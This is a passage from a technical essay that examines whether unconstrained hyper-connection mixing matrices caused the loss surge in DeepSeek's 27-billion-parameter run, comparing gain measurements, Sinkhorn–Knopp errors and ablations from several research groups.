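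It is also unclear how closely DeepSeek's HC model followed the original recipe. Besides exempting the static connection values from weight decay, ByteDance rescaled each sublayer's initial output weights by a factor of √n to keep the final output at its usual size when the network sums the streams. DeepSeek does not say whether it rescaled these weights.

However, a missing exemption from weight decay would not easily explain the amplification. With DeepSeek's settings, weight decay removes 0.004% of a value at each step at the full learning rate. If nothing counteracted it, it would have reduced a diagonal entry of the mixing matrix from 1 to about 0.64 by step 12,000. Signals would then have shrunk with depth instead of growing.

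The mHC model's starting point is also uncertain, because DeepSeek gives the initial scale α as 0.01 for both designs but does not list mHC's initial static values. The mixing matrices cannot start exactly at the identity, since the exponential in the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure makes every entry positive.

### One run of each design

DeepSeek shows one 27-billion-parameter run per design and reports no repeats with different starting weights or a different order of data. Loss spikes also occur in ordinary models, sometimes for reasons engineers never identify. If all three designs were equally likely to have a surge and exactly one run had one, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the HC run, so the surge alone is weak evidence against HC.

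The gradient norm is better evidence because it compares the designs over many steps instead of relying on one event. But steps from the same run are not independent tests, because once a run enters a bad region of parameter space, its gradients may stay unstable for a long time, whatever the initial cause. A second HC run with the data in a different order would have shown whether the instability recurred, and whether it did so near step 12,000.

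DeepSeek does not report trying other learning rates for the HC model. It lists one base rate for each model whose training text grew in proportion to its size: 0.00086 at 3 billion parameters, 0.00059 at 9 billion and 0.0004 at 27 billion. Lowering the rate is one of the first things engineers try when a run is unstable. The reported results therefore don't show whether tuning alone, such as lowering the rate to 0.0003, would have prevented the surge with little loss of quality. If HC had surged at every reasonable rate, the case for changing the design would be much stronger.

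The evidence that the problem grows with scale is also thin. DeepSeek's scaling experiments at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters compare mHC only with the baseline, as does a longer run that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about a trillion tokens. The scaling experiments show that the advantage of mHC shrinks only slightly as models grow. DeepSeek says larger in-house experiments support this finding, but it gives no figures.

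DeepSeek's published runs show HC's instability only at 27 billion parameters, and don't show how HC behaved in the smaller models. Introl gives a table in which HC's gain rises from about 50 at 3 billion parameters to 300 at 9 billion and 3,000 at 27 billion, but only the last figure matches anything DeepSeek reported. A steady increase with depth would fit the theory well, but the 27B model also differs from the smaller ones in width, batch size and learning rate.

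## How DeepSeek measured the amplification

To test whether the mixing matrices made the HC run unstable, DeepSeek calculated how much their product could enlarge a signal in the 27-billion-parameter model. Loss curves show the instability but can't show whether the matrices were responsible. The amplification peaked at about 3,000 times, which is DeepSeek's main evidence that compounding mixing matrices caused the instability.

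### Calculating the gain

*mHC* calls the measure the Amax gain magnitude ("amax" is programmers' shorthand for a maximum absolute value). To calculate it, DeepSeek runs a sequence of text through the model and records the mixing matrices at every sublayer. These matrices differ from token to token, so DeepSeek multiplies the ones between two depths separately for each token to get the composite mapping. Its largest row sum, in absolute value, is the forward gain, and its largest column sum is the backward gain. DeepSeek then averages over all the tokens in the sequence.

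Suppose that for one token, two successive sublayers have these matrices:

H₁ has rows (1.0, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9)

H₂ has rows (1.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 1.0)

The signal meets H₁ first, so the composite mapping is H₂H₁, which has rows (1.21, 0.33) and (0.40, 0.96).

| Mapping | Row sums | Column sums | Forward gain | Backward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| H₂ | 1.3, 1.3 | 1.5, 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
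| H₂H₁ | 1.54, 1.36 | 1.61, 1.29 | 1.54 | 1.61 |

If both streams held the value 1 before the two mixing steps, the first would hold 1.54 afterwards. If a second token had a forward gain of 1.10, the two tokens' average gain would be 1.32.

When the sums use absolute values of the entries, a composite gain is at most the product of the single gains, here 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 in the forward direction.

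### The gains in HC and mHC

DeepSeek plots HC's gains at single sublayers beside its composite gains, but the only HC value it states is the composite peak of 3,000. This peak is an average over tokens, so at least one token must have had a gain that high. If all 60 sublayers had the same gain, each would need a gain of 1.143 to reach 3,000, so this is the lowest average rate per sublayer that could have produced the peak. If the amplification built up over fewer sublayers, or if some matrices reduced it, the rest must have had higher gains.

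The composite gain in the mHC model reached a maximum of about 1.6, nearly 1,900 times lower.

DeepSeek also shows some of the matrices in full. In the HC model, when the largest gain was high, the other values tended to be large too. DeepSeek interprets this as general instability on all the paths between streams. But repeated multiplication tends to produce this pattern wherever the amplification starts. In the earlier example with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), all four entries of the 60-sublayer product are close to 152. Even if a single matrix did most of the amplifying, the mixing before and after it would spread the effect to every stream, so the large entries don't show how many matrices caused the amplification.

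In *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Li, Sha and Yang (2026) point out that many entries of the single-sublayer mHC matrices, by contrast, lie between 0.05 and 0.5, while all entries of the long composites lie between about 0.17 and 0.35. A matrix that replaced every stream with the average of all four would have 0.25 everywhere, so these composites come close to plain averaging. Li and colleagues proved that if no entry of any single matrix is below 0.02, every entry of the composite over 30 sublayers is within 0.091 of 0.25.

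The Amax gain cannot detect the loss of information that occurs when mixing makes the streams more alike. The identity matrix keeps the streams separate and the averaging matrix makes them identical, but both have a gain of 1 because their rows and columns sum to 1. A gain of 1 in mHC therefore confirms that the mean of the streams is preserved, but not that the differences between them are.

### Why mHC's gain is not exactly 1

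Perfectly doubly stochastic matrices would give forward and backward gains of exactly 1. DeepSeek stops the Sinkhorn–Knopp iteration after 20 rounds. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so the remaining error is in the column sums and appears in the backward gain. *AOT-POT* (2026), which uses the same iteration in models of physical systems, reports a similar pattern, with a forward gain of exactly 1.0 at every sublayer and composite gains below 2.0.

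The column errors compound with depth. Suppose the column sums of successive matrices differ from 1 by at most δ₁, δ₂ and so on. Li and colleagues proved that, as long as none of these errors exceeds 0.5, each column sum of the composite mapping is at most

exp(δ₁ + δ₂ + …)

DeepSeek's maximum of 1.6 is exp(0.47), so an error of about 0.8% in each of 60 sublayers would produce it if every error pushed the same column in the same direction. If some canceled, the individual errors would have to be larger.

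Li and colleagues also explain that the iteration converges slowly when the finished matrix preserves most of the difference between streams. Let σ be the largest fraction of any such difference that the matrix preserves. Once the iteration is close to its limit, each round multiplies the remaining column error by about σ². The matrix with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) preserves a third of the difference, so the error should fall ninefold per round, which matches the column errors of 0.099, 0.011 and 0.001 in the earlier worked example. A two-stream matrix with 0.99 on the diagonal preserves 98% of the difference, so each round removes only about 4% of the error.

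The iteration is therefore slowest for the matrices that best keep the streams distinct. In numerical tests with four streams, Li and colleagues counted the rounds needed to reduce the column error to 0.001. They describe each matrix by its horizon, roughly the number of sublayers over which differences between streams shrink to about a third of their original size.

| Horizon of the matrix | Rounds needed |
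|---|---|
| 5 sublayers | 13 |
| 10 sublayers | 23 |
| 50 sublayers | 81 |

They estimate that 20 rounds are enough to explain DeepSeek's total error only if the matrices have horizons of up to about eight sublayers. They call this a heuristic because the σ² rule is exact only near the end of the iteration.

A backward gain of 1.6 is still a small departure from the ideal. If every row of a non-negative matrix sums to 1 and no column sums to more than 1.6, the matrix can increase the combined length of the streams, or of their gradients, by a factor of at most √1.6, about 1.26.

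### What averaging over tokens hides

In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) argue that DeepSeek's averages make the Sinkhorn error look smaller than it is. They trained small models with their own implementation of mHC, the largest with 24 layers and about 0.36 billion parameters. They then ran these models on 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens and recorded each token's mixing matrices separately.

Most single matrices had column sums close to 1, but the worst were off by up to 100%. In the product over all 24 layers, even the median column sum could be far from 1, and the worst was off by up to 220%, a sum of 3.2. The errors were smaller in a model with six layers.

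Averaging the matrices across tokens can hide such errors completely. Suppose both rows of one token's matrix are (0.75, 0.25), so its columns sum to 1.5 and 0.5, and both rows of another token's matrix are (0.25, 0.75). The average of the two matrices has 0.5 in every position, so it is doubly stochastic. But each token's matrix has a backward gain of 1.5, so the average gain is also 1.5.

Each matrix that DeepSeek shows in full is itself an average over tokens, which can also exaggerate how much the streams mix. If the matrices for half the tokens leave two streams in place and those for the other half swap them, every entry of the average matrix is 0.5, even though no individual matrix blends the streams. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's matrices look much more mixed than the near-identity ones in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, which come from a smaller mHC model.

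DeepSeek's description suggests that, for the gain curves, it calculated each token's gain and then averaged the results. This keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling, but an average doesn't show how the gain varies between tokens. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the length used in training, an average of 3,000 could mean that every token had a gain of about 3,000, or that one token had a gain of 12 million and the rest had almost none. In the first case the whole network is amplifying, while the second would point to something unusual about one token, and a typical batch might contain few like it.

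The large errors that Yang and Gao found start with the exponential at the beginning of the Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure. If two inputs differ by 30, their exponentials differ by a factor of about 10¹³. Yang and Gao measured an input range of at least 30 in 27.9% of the matrices. The range was only about 8 when training began, so training had widened it considerably.

They illustrate the effect with a three-stream matrix in which some entries are as small as 10⁻¹³. After 20 rounds, its columns sum to about 1.82, 0.59 and 0.59. (The paper prints the first sum as 1.92, but three rows that each sum to 1 cannot add up to more than 3.)

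Even the worst of these errors is far smaller than HC's amplification, because the four column sums of an mHC mapping always add up to 4. If one column sums to 3.2, a single old stream supplies 80% of the total weight in the new streams, and gradients flow mostly back to it. But the combined length of the streams can grow by a factor of at most √3.2, or about 1.8.

Yang and Gao's mHC-lite avoids the iteration by making each mixing matrix a weighted average of the 24 permutation matrices for four streams, so each matrix is exactly doubly stochastic. In their largest model, this made the gradient norm slightly lower and steadier than with mHC.

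The effect on loss was less clear. Yang and Gao compared the two methods at three model sizes on two datasets. mHC-lite had the lower validation loss in three of the six comparisons, mHC in two, and they tied in one. The largest difference was 0.019, in favour of mHC-lite. The accumulated error therefore did little visible harm in these runs, although each used only about 1.3 billion tokens. In a later stress test of a much larger model, Zhang and colleagues recorded a case where the iteration failed badly.

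### Two readings of the definition

DeepSeek defines the forward gain in two ways. The main text of *mHC* uses the "maximum absolute value of the row sums", which means adding the entries of each row and then dropping any minus sign. The plot's caption uses the "maximum absolute row sum", which usually means dropping the minus signs before adding. The two definitions give the same result for mHC, whose mixing matrices have no negative entries, but can give very different results for HC.

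| Rows of the matrix | Gain if signs are dropped after adding | Gain if signs are dropped before adding | Effect on what the streams share | Effect on their difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | × 1 | × 0 |
| (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 0.9 |
| (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1) | 0.9 | 1.1 | × 0.9 | × 1.1 |
| (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 1 | 3 | × 1 | × 3 |

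The last matrix leaves two equal streams unchanged, because each of its rows sums to 1, but it turns streams of 1 and −1 into 3 and −3. After ten such sublayers, the difference between the streams is 59,049 times larger, while the gain as defined in the main text is still 1. This could matter in practice, because Zhu and colleagues found negative weights in the trained hyper-connections of their 1-billion-parameter model.

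Under either reading, the worst-case gain was at least 3,000, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. If DeepSeek followed the main text, the gain may have been much higher.

Whether a row's entries are added with or without their signs affects what the total means for a real signal. If they add up to 3,000 with their signs included, four streams that all hold the same value will produce a value 3,000 times larger. This is a realistic danger because the streams start out as identical copies. If the total is 3,000 only when the signs are ignored, the streams would need a particular pattern of positive and negative values to grow that much, and they may never have it.

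The spectral norm, on which *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* bases its constraint, avoids this ambiguity. It is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any input, and it equals 3 for the last matrix in the table. With four streams, a gain of 3,000 under either definition implies a spectral norm of at least 1,500, so the composite mapping could amplify some signals by at least that factor.

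### What the gain leaves out

The gain of 3,000 describes how much the mixing matrices could amplify a signal. DeepSeek presents it as confirmation that the residual streams were exploding, but does not report how large the streams actually became, which depends on what they contained. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) has a gain of 304 over 60 sublayers, yet it shrinks streams of 1 and −1 to less than a five-hundredth of their size. The streams also collect new output at every sublayer, which the composite mapping from an early depth does not include.

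The backward gain likewise covers only part of the gradient, and normalisation can offset much of the growth. DeepSeek could have tested its explanation more directly by plotting the lengths of the streams and their gradients at each depth, for both HC and the baseline. If these had grown along with the composite gain, the evidence linking that gain to the unstable gradient norm would be much stronger.

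A bigger gap is that DeepSeek does not say at which training step it took the matrices, so it is unclear whether the amplification came before or after the loss surge. If the matrices come from just before step 12,000, the high gain preceded the surge and could have caused it. If they come from shortly afterwards, the surge may have disrupted the matrices and produced the high gain. If they come from the end of training, when the HC model was outperforming the baseline on all eight benchmarks, the measurement would show that a network can work well with a gain of 3,000.

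Measuring the gain at a series of checkpoints would show whether it rose before the surge. A steady rise from 1 into the hundreds or thousands beforehand would support DeepSeek's account. If the gain instead stayed high for thousands of steps without trouble, that would suggest something else was needed to set off the surge. A rise beforehand would not prove causation, since a third factor could drive both. To test for causation, engineers could restart the run from a checkpoint before the surge, limit the mixing matrices from there on, and see whether the surge still happened.

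### Tracing what reaches each sublayer

The weights that Zhang and colleagues calculated between pairs of sublayers take the gates into account as well as the mixing. The coefficient for an earlier sublayer k and a later sublayer j is

c_{j,k} = H_pre,j P_{k+1→j} H_postᵀ,k

An amplified direction counts only if the earlier sublayer writes to it and the later one reads from it.

The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) shows how much the gates matter. If an earlier sublayer writes to both streams with weight 1 and a later one reads their average, the coefficient is 1 no matter how many of these matrices lie between them, because equal writes create no difference between the streams for the matrices to amplify. But if the earlier sublayer writes only to the first stream and the later one reads only from that stream, ten of these matrices give a coefficient of 29,525. For the same number of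 matrices, the Amax gain is the same in both cases because its calculation leaves out the gates.

Zhang and colleagues compared two of their 48-sublayer models, one with unconstrained mixing and fixed gates, the other with identity mixing and learned gates. They sampled 256 token positions from each of 1,024 sequences, 262,144 in all, and recorded the largest absolute coefficient among these tokens for every pair of sublayers. The model with unconstrained mixing had the higher peaks.

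In that model, every sublayer reads the average of all four streams and writes to each with a weight of 1, so the coefficient is the average of the composite mapping's signed row sums. This is close to DeepSeek's forward gain as the main text defines it. However, Zhang and colleagues average over the rows and take the most extreme token, whereas DeepSeek takes the most extreme row and averages over the tokens, so the sizes of the two measures are not directly comparable.

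Like the gain, the coefficients leave out the effect of normalisation, and Zhang and colleagues note that they are not derivatives of the whole network.

Their results support their caution that large coefficients alone do not establish instability. They took both sets from the final checkpoints, where the model with the higher peaks had a slightly better benchmark average (56.0 against 55.4).

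## Results from other groups' training runs

DeepSeek's evidence of instability comes from a single run. If unconstrained mixing matrices regularly destabilise large models, other developers who used them should have seen instability too. ByteDance had already trained models with up to 7 billion parameters. In 2026 the developer Taylor Kolasinski trained smaller ones, and a team from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and several universities trained larger ones. No account of these runs describes any of them diverging.

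Some groups also ran ablations, experiments that fix or remove one part of a design to measure its contribution. DeepSeek's ablation suggested that the mixing matrices were the most valuable part of hyper-connections. Later ablations give good reason to doubt this, which matters because DeepSeek blames the same matrices for the instability.

### ByteDance's smooth runs

Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance trained each of their language models on 500 billion tokens, almost twice as many as DeepSeek used for its 27-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's surge came after about 63 billion tokens, so ByteDance's runs continued far beyond that point.

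At 1 billion parameters, the ByteDance team tried one, two, four and eight streams, each with and without the tanh function. They saw no loss spikes in any experiment with token-dependent connections. At 7 billion parameters, their result was the reverse of DeepSeek's. The model with ordinary residual connections had frequent loss spikes, while the one with hyper-connections had none and reached a lower validation loss (2.559 against 2.581).

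These results are better evidence against large spikes than against a small surge. Zhu and colleagues smoothed their training curves with a running average that gave each new loss a weight of 1%, so a jump of 0.5 that lasted one step would raise the plotted curve by 0.005. A longer rise would be easier to see, but one of only 0.01 or 0.02 would still be easy to miss without a plot of the gap between two models' losses, like DeepSeek's.

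ByteDance also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of which are used per token. Its architecture is the closest of the three to DeepSeek's, but Zhu and colleagues do not discuss spikes in its training. The model's training loss was about 0.027 below the baseline's, and it needed roughly half as much text to match the baseline on many measures.

ByteDance's dense model is slightly deeper than DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model and uses more parameters per token (6.9 billion against 4.1 billion), so neither depth nor computation per token can explain the surge by itself. But ByteDance did not track the gain of the composite mapping during training. The dense model's run may have been smooth because the gain stayed low, or because a high gain did no harm.

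### Kolasinski's reproductions

The developer Kolasinski measured how much unconstrained hyper-connections amplified signals in a model with only 10 million parameters, and found an increase of about 7-fold. Kolasinski reported the result in January 2026 in *Reproducing DeepSeek's MHC*, writing on the forum Hacker News as taykolasinski.

An early version of the code hid the effect. According to *The 10,000x Explosion* (2026), a blogger's summary of the project, Kolasinski had accidentally merged the streams back into one at every layer. The mistake was easy to miss because the arrays still had the right shape. Keeping the streams separate revealed the amplification, which the summary gives as 9.2-fold instead of 7-fold. The same mistake in another group's code could make hyper-connections look stable when the group had not really tested them.

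Kolasinski then moved from a laptop to a rented machine with eight H100 processors and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. *10,924x* reports an amplification of 10,924-fold in these runs. That is more than three times DeepSeek's peak, although Kolasinski's model was about a sixteenth of the size. The result contradicts Introl's table, in which the gain rises steadily with model size.

The 1.7-billion-parameter run apparently did not diverge. *The 10,000x Explosion* credits gradient clipping with preventing NaN ("not a number") values, which result from invalid calculations and usually end a run. But it describes no run without clipping, so the model might have avoided NaNs anyway. It also gives no losses for the two designs, so the effect on quality is unknown.

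It isn't clear what the 10,924 refers to, but Kolasinski probably measured the mixing matrices alone, as DeepSeek did. The blogger's summary gives mHC's amplification as exactly 1.0 at every depth, and streams that keep collecting new outputs would be unlikely to stay the same size. The actual streams may therefore have grown far less. In the forum discussion, though, taykolasinski described the amplification as values growing during the forward pass. If that meant the streams themselves, 7-fold growth would not be unusual, because another user, who had tried mHC in a small vision model, replied that values grew 3-fold to 10-fold even with ordinary residual connections.

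The summary also traces the instability to layer 0, where the token's initial vector enters the network. DeepSeek attributes instability to small gains that compound over many sublayers. If a single matrix at layer 0 produced most of Kolasinski's gain of 10,924, the cause was different, and limiting that matrix might have been enough to prevent the instability. A plot of the gain at each sublayer would show whether it did.

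Software Wrighter Lab's *Deepseek Papers (1/3)* (2026), a post on a personal programming blog, reports that hyper-connections became unstable at 48 layers in a small demonstration. But the post reduces the design to two learned weights, one for the layer's output and one for its input. A learned weight on the input is the kind of change that He and colleagues tested on a single stream in 2016, and its failure shows little about matrices that mix several streams.

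Most later papers on the subject cite the instability to justify a new method but do not try to reproduce it. Yang and Gao, for example, write in their abstract that unconstrained matrices can compromise stability, and then compare their method with DeepSeek's.

### Unconstrained mixing at 15 billion parameters

The largest published models with unconstrained mixing, apart from DeepSeek's, come from the Xiaohongshu team. Zhang and colleagues trained twelve versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them used per token. Ten of these versions show what the gates and the mixing matrix contribute:

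| Read and write gates | Mixing matrix | Validation loss | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary residual) | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| HC's | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 55.8 |
| HC's | Identity | 1.664 | 55.1 |
| mHC's | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| mHC's | Doubly stochastic | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| mHC's | Identity | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Both fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Both fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |
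| Read fixed, write learned | Identity | 1.676 | 53.6 |
| Read learned, write fixed | Identity | 1.678 | 52.8 |

Three of these models have unconstrained mixing matrices, and they have the three highest benchmark averages. The best of the three also uses mHC's gates. Its matrices are even less restricted than ByteDance's, because Zhang and colleagues added the learned values directly to the identity without a tanh. Unconstrained mixing can therefore produce a good model at this size.

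However, a good final result does not prove that training was smooth, because DeepSeek's HC model also beat its baseline despite the surge. Zhang and colleagues do not publish gradient norms for their unconstrained models, so one of those models could have had a surge and recovered.

Here is how the larger runs with unconstrained mixing compare:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Sublayers | Reported outcome |
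|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 7 billion, dense | 6.9 billion | 64 | No spikes; lower loss than baseline |
| ByteDance, 7 billion, mixture of experts | 1.3 billion | 32 | Lower loss than baseline |
| Xiaohongshu team, 15 billion, mixture of experts (three versions) | 1 billion | 48 | Lower loss than baseline |
| DeepSeek, 27 billion, mixture of experts | 4.1 billion | 60 | Loss surge and unstable gradient norm; higher benchmark scores than baseline |

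DeepSeek's model has the most total parameters, but it differs from the others in too many other ways to show that size caused the instability. Its learning rate does not look like an obvious cause. Zhang and colleagues list a peak rate of 0.0009, more than twice DeepSeek's 0.0004. They used the Muon optimiser for most of the network but, like DeepSeek, used AdamW for the gate parameters. If the listed rate also applied to their mixing matrices, those matrices could have changed more than twice as much per step as DeepSeek's.

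Zhang and colleagues clipped gradients at a norm of 1.0, and Kolasinski also used clipping, but DeepSeek does not list it among its settings. Clipping could explain why the other groups' models trained without obvious trouble despite high gains. To test this, DeepSeek would have to repeat the 27-billion-parameter run with the same data and change only the clipping.

### Why the order of an ablation matters

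DeepSeek's ablation starts with all three parts fixed and makes them learnable one after another. The read gate initially takes the average of the streams, the write gate adds the sublayer's full output to each one, and the mixing matrix is the identity. *mHC* reports how far the loss fell at each stage:

| Learned parts | Total reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Mixing matrix | 0.022 |
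| Mixing matrix and read gate | 0.025 |
| All three | 0.027 |

DeepSeek concluded that the mixing matrix contributes most, but it added the matrix before the other parts. If two parts can do much the same job, whichever is added first will appear to contribute nearly all of the effect.

In the 15-billion-parameter models, the measured benefits of mixing and learned gates depended strongly on which was added first. When Zhang and colleagues added unconstrained mixing to fixed gates, the loss fell from 1.678 to 1.660, a reduction of 0.018, which is close to DeepSeek's result under the same conditions. Adding mHC's learned gates then lowered the loss by another 0.003. When the team added the learned gates first, the loss fell by 0.018, and adding the mixing matrix then lowered it by only 0.003.

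With HC's original gates, the order in which gates and mixing are added matters a little less. Adding the gates first lowers the loss by 0.014, and then adding mixing lowers it by another 0.004. If mixing is added first, the gates produce no measurable further reduction.

The two groups' results are therefore consistent. Mixing helps a lot when the gates are fixed, but learned gates alone help about as much. DeepSeek did not publish results for the reverse order, which would have shown that learned gates with identity mixing are a serious alternative.

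Loss can also understate the value of the gates. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports results for models with 25 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are used per token. Making the connections depend on the token lowered the loss by only 0.002, but raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.5. DeepSeek attributes a similarly small loss reduction of 0.005 to learned gates, and gives no benchmark scores for this ablation.

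### Why mixing looks essential when the gates are fixed

Simple algebra explains both results. It also shows that DeepSeek tested mixing under conditions where its constraint would have made the matrices useless.

The streams begin as copies of a vector s. With fixed gates, a sublayer reads their average, which is s, and adds the same output F(s) to each. If the mixing matrix is the identity, the streams stay equal and the model is an ordinary residual network with redundant copies.

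A mixing matrix can make the streams differ only if its rows have different sums. Suppose the two rows of a matrix sum to 1.2 and 0.8. After mixing and writing, the streams hold

first stream: 1.2s + F(s)

second stream: 0.8s + F(s)

The first stream now contains relatively more of the old signal, and the second relatively more of the new output. Later matrices can combine the two in different proportions to adjust how much weight each earlier sublayer gets.

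Doubly stochastic mixing did not improve the Xiaohongshu team's fixed-gate model, whose loss of 1.678 was the same as the ordinary residual model's. This is because each row of a doubly stochastic matrix sums to 1, so mixing equal streams leaves them unchanged. With fixed gates, the model is therefore equivalent to an ordinary residual network.

With fixed gates, then, the benefit of mixing comes entirely from row sums that differ from 1. Row sums above 1 also let a signal grow from one sublayer to the next. The 0.022 that DeepSeek measured has the same source as the amplification it wanted to prevent, and its constraint removes both.

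DeepSeek's complete design avoids this problem because its learned gates write different amounts to each stream, so doubly stochastic mixing can move information between streams that differ. But the benefit seems tiny. With mHC's gates, the 15-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.659 with doubly stochastic mixing and 1.660 with the identity, and its benchmark average was 0.4 points lower.

The same reasoning explains why both gates need to be learned when there is no mixing. If only the read gate is learned, the streams remain equal, and the gate can only rescale their common value. The sublayer normalises its input, which cancels the rescaling, so this model is equivalent to an ordinary residual network. Its loss was 1.678. If only the write gate is learned and every sublayer reads the average of the streams, that average behaves like a single stream with an adjustable weight on each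 new output. This model's loss was 1.676, consistent with ByteDance's finding that learned weights on one stream do not help.

These disguised residual networks also give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. Three models in the ablation are equivalent to one another and had the same loss to three decimal places. Their benchmark averages were 52.4, 52.5 and 52.8, and their scores on C3, a Chinese reading test, ranged from 75.9 to 78.1. A difference of 0.4 points in the average, like the one between identity and doubly stochastic mixing, is therefore within the noise. The 1.2-point advantage of unconstrained over doubly stochastic mixing is harder to attribute to chance, although three models are too few to measure the noise reliably.

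ByteDance's ablation was less restrictive. When Zhu and colleagues froze the read gates and mixing matrices at their starting values, each sublayer still read one particular stream, in rotation, so the write gates could send an output mainly to the sublayers that read a given stream. Training the write gates in this setup lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's validation loss from 2.811 to 2.802. Training all three parts lowered it to 2.781, and training only the read gates and mixing matrices lowered it to 2.783. Most of the improvement came from these two parts, but ByteDance always froze them together, so its results can't separate their effects.

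### Several streams without mixing

In the forum discussion of Kolasinski's first post, one user asked why the mixing matrix couldn't be the identity, with the gates making up for the lost flexibility. DeepSeek's answer was that the streams need to exchange information. But they can do this without a mixing matrix, because a sublayer can read one stream and write its output to another.

Separate streams also let a sublayer's output reach later sublayers at different strengths. Suppose the sublayer writes to two streams with weights of 1.5 and 0.1. A later sublayer that reads only the first stream receives the output at 1.5 times its size, while one that reads only the second receives a tenth of it. With a single residual stream, both would receive the same amount. With identity mixing, these weights stay the same no matter how many sublayers are in between.

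The Qwen Team found that trained models use their streams in this way. Its design, called the gated residual, has four streams and no mixing matrix. In five models of this type, one stream carried outputs over long distances, typically about 11 layers, while the other three typically carried them over fewer than four layers. In a 20-layer model, the output of the first sublayer made up 13.8% of the input to the attention sublayer in layer 15, compared with 2.0% in an otherwise identical model with one stream.

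Even very simple connections help. The Qwen Team tried a version in which each sublayer writes to a single stream in rotation and reads all four with learned weights that are the same for every token. This has no mixing and almost no extra arithmetic, but it still lowered the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model by about 0.01. The more elaborate versions went further:

| Residual connections in the Qwen Team's 25-billion-parameter model | Loss | Benchmark average |
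|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.617 | 50.9 |
| mHC, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.5 |
| mHC, weights that depend on the token | 1.594 | 54.5 |
| Gated residual, no mixing | 1.590 | 54.7 |

The team concluded that a mixing matrix brings no significant improvement once reading and writing are expressive enough. This agrees with the 15-billion-parameter results, where mixing added little after the gates.

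The table alone does not isolate the effect of mixing, because the gated residual also has a far more flexible read gate. It gives a separate weight to every number in every stream, while mHC gives each stream a single weight. For streams of width d, the matrices that calculate the gated residual's read weights contain d² values per sublayer. At the width of DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model, that would be about 6.6 million values, or 27 times as many as in mHC's projections. Some of this extra capacity may compensate for the missing mixing matrix. The Qwen Team does not report figures for the gated residual with mixing added back, and it did not include unconstrained mixing in the table.

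Zhang and colleagues made the cleaner comparison because they changed only the mixing matrix. They repeated it on 30-billion-parameter models with 64 sublayers. Both mHC and identity hyper-connections reached a loss of 1.561, against 1.579 for ordinary residual connections. Over fourteen benchmarks, mHC averaged 62.9, identity hyper-connections 62.8, and the ordinary model 59.3. At a size close to that of DeepSeek's test model, nearly all the benefit of mHC remained without the mixing.

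This may be because trained models often make little use of their mixing matrices. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied several language models and found that mixing often stays close to the identity after an early stage of training, and that most of the signal tends to gather in one dominant stream. Replacing a matrix with the identity should have little effect on performance if the matrix is already close to it.

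However, unconstrained matrices would not be safe even if they stayed close to the identity, because small shifts in each matrix can compound into a very large gain.

These ablations make only a narrow case for unconstrained mixing. It gave the best result at 15 billion parameters, but it beat identity hyper-connections by only 0.003 in loss and 0.8 points on the benchmarks. For a developer spending millions of dollars on a training run, such a small gain may not justify even a modest risk of instability. Zhang and colleagues dropped the mixing and kept the gates in their own design, SimpleHC.

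Removing the mixing matrix prevents amplification by the composite mapping, but it did not make training steadier at ordinary learning rates. Zhang and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the gradient norm within windows of 1,000 steps. After warm-up, it peaked at 0.206 for mHC, 0.248 for identity hyper-connections and 0.032 for SimpleHC. mHC and identity hyper-connections later settled into similar ranges. SimpleHC also has identity mixing, but it calculates the gates for four successive sublayers from the same earlier state of the streams. Its steadier gradient therefore came from how it calculates the gates, not from the absence of mixing.

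### Sigmoid and tanh gates

Without mixing matrices, the gates are the only learned connections left, so their activation function matters more. HC uses tanh and mHC uses a sigmoid. The Qwen Team compared the two and found that the sigmoid gave better loss and training stability, but it reports no figures for either.

The 15-billion-parameter models suggest that the choice of gate function has little effect on loss. With identity mixing, HC's gates gave a loss only 0.004 higher than mHC's, and the two kinds of gate also differ in the information they receive. To separate the two differences, Zhang and colleagues kept the sigmoid but limited one gate at a time to information from a single stream. The loss rose by 0.001 when they limited the read gate and by 0.003 when they limited the write gate. If these increases are additive, they account for the entire gap of 0.004, and the choice of function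 contributes nothing to it.

The stability claim is more plausible, since positive read weights stop similar streams from cancelling each other out. But the Qwen Team also found that sigmoid gates worked better inside attention sublayers, which have no parallel streams to cancel. The advantage may therefore not be specific to hyper-connections.

ByteDance's models used tanh gates and trained without spikes, so tanh gates do not reliably cause instability. The gates could still have contributed to the surge in DeepSeek's model, which had both tanh gates and unconstrained mixing. None of these runs shows which of the two mattered more.

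## Tests at deliberately high learning rates

A stress test is a cheaper way to study instability than repeating DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter run with one change at a time. Developers train a model at several times its normal learning rate, so that problems that might otherwise require a huge model or a very long run appear sooner. In 2026 the Xiaohongshu team tested mHC this way, and it became severely unstable, while hyper-connections without mixing did not.

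### Provoking instability in smaller models

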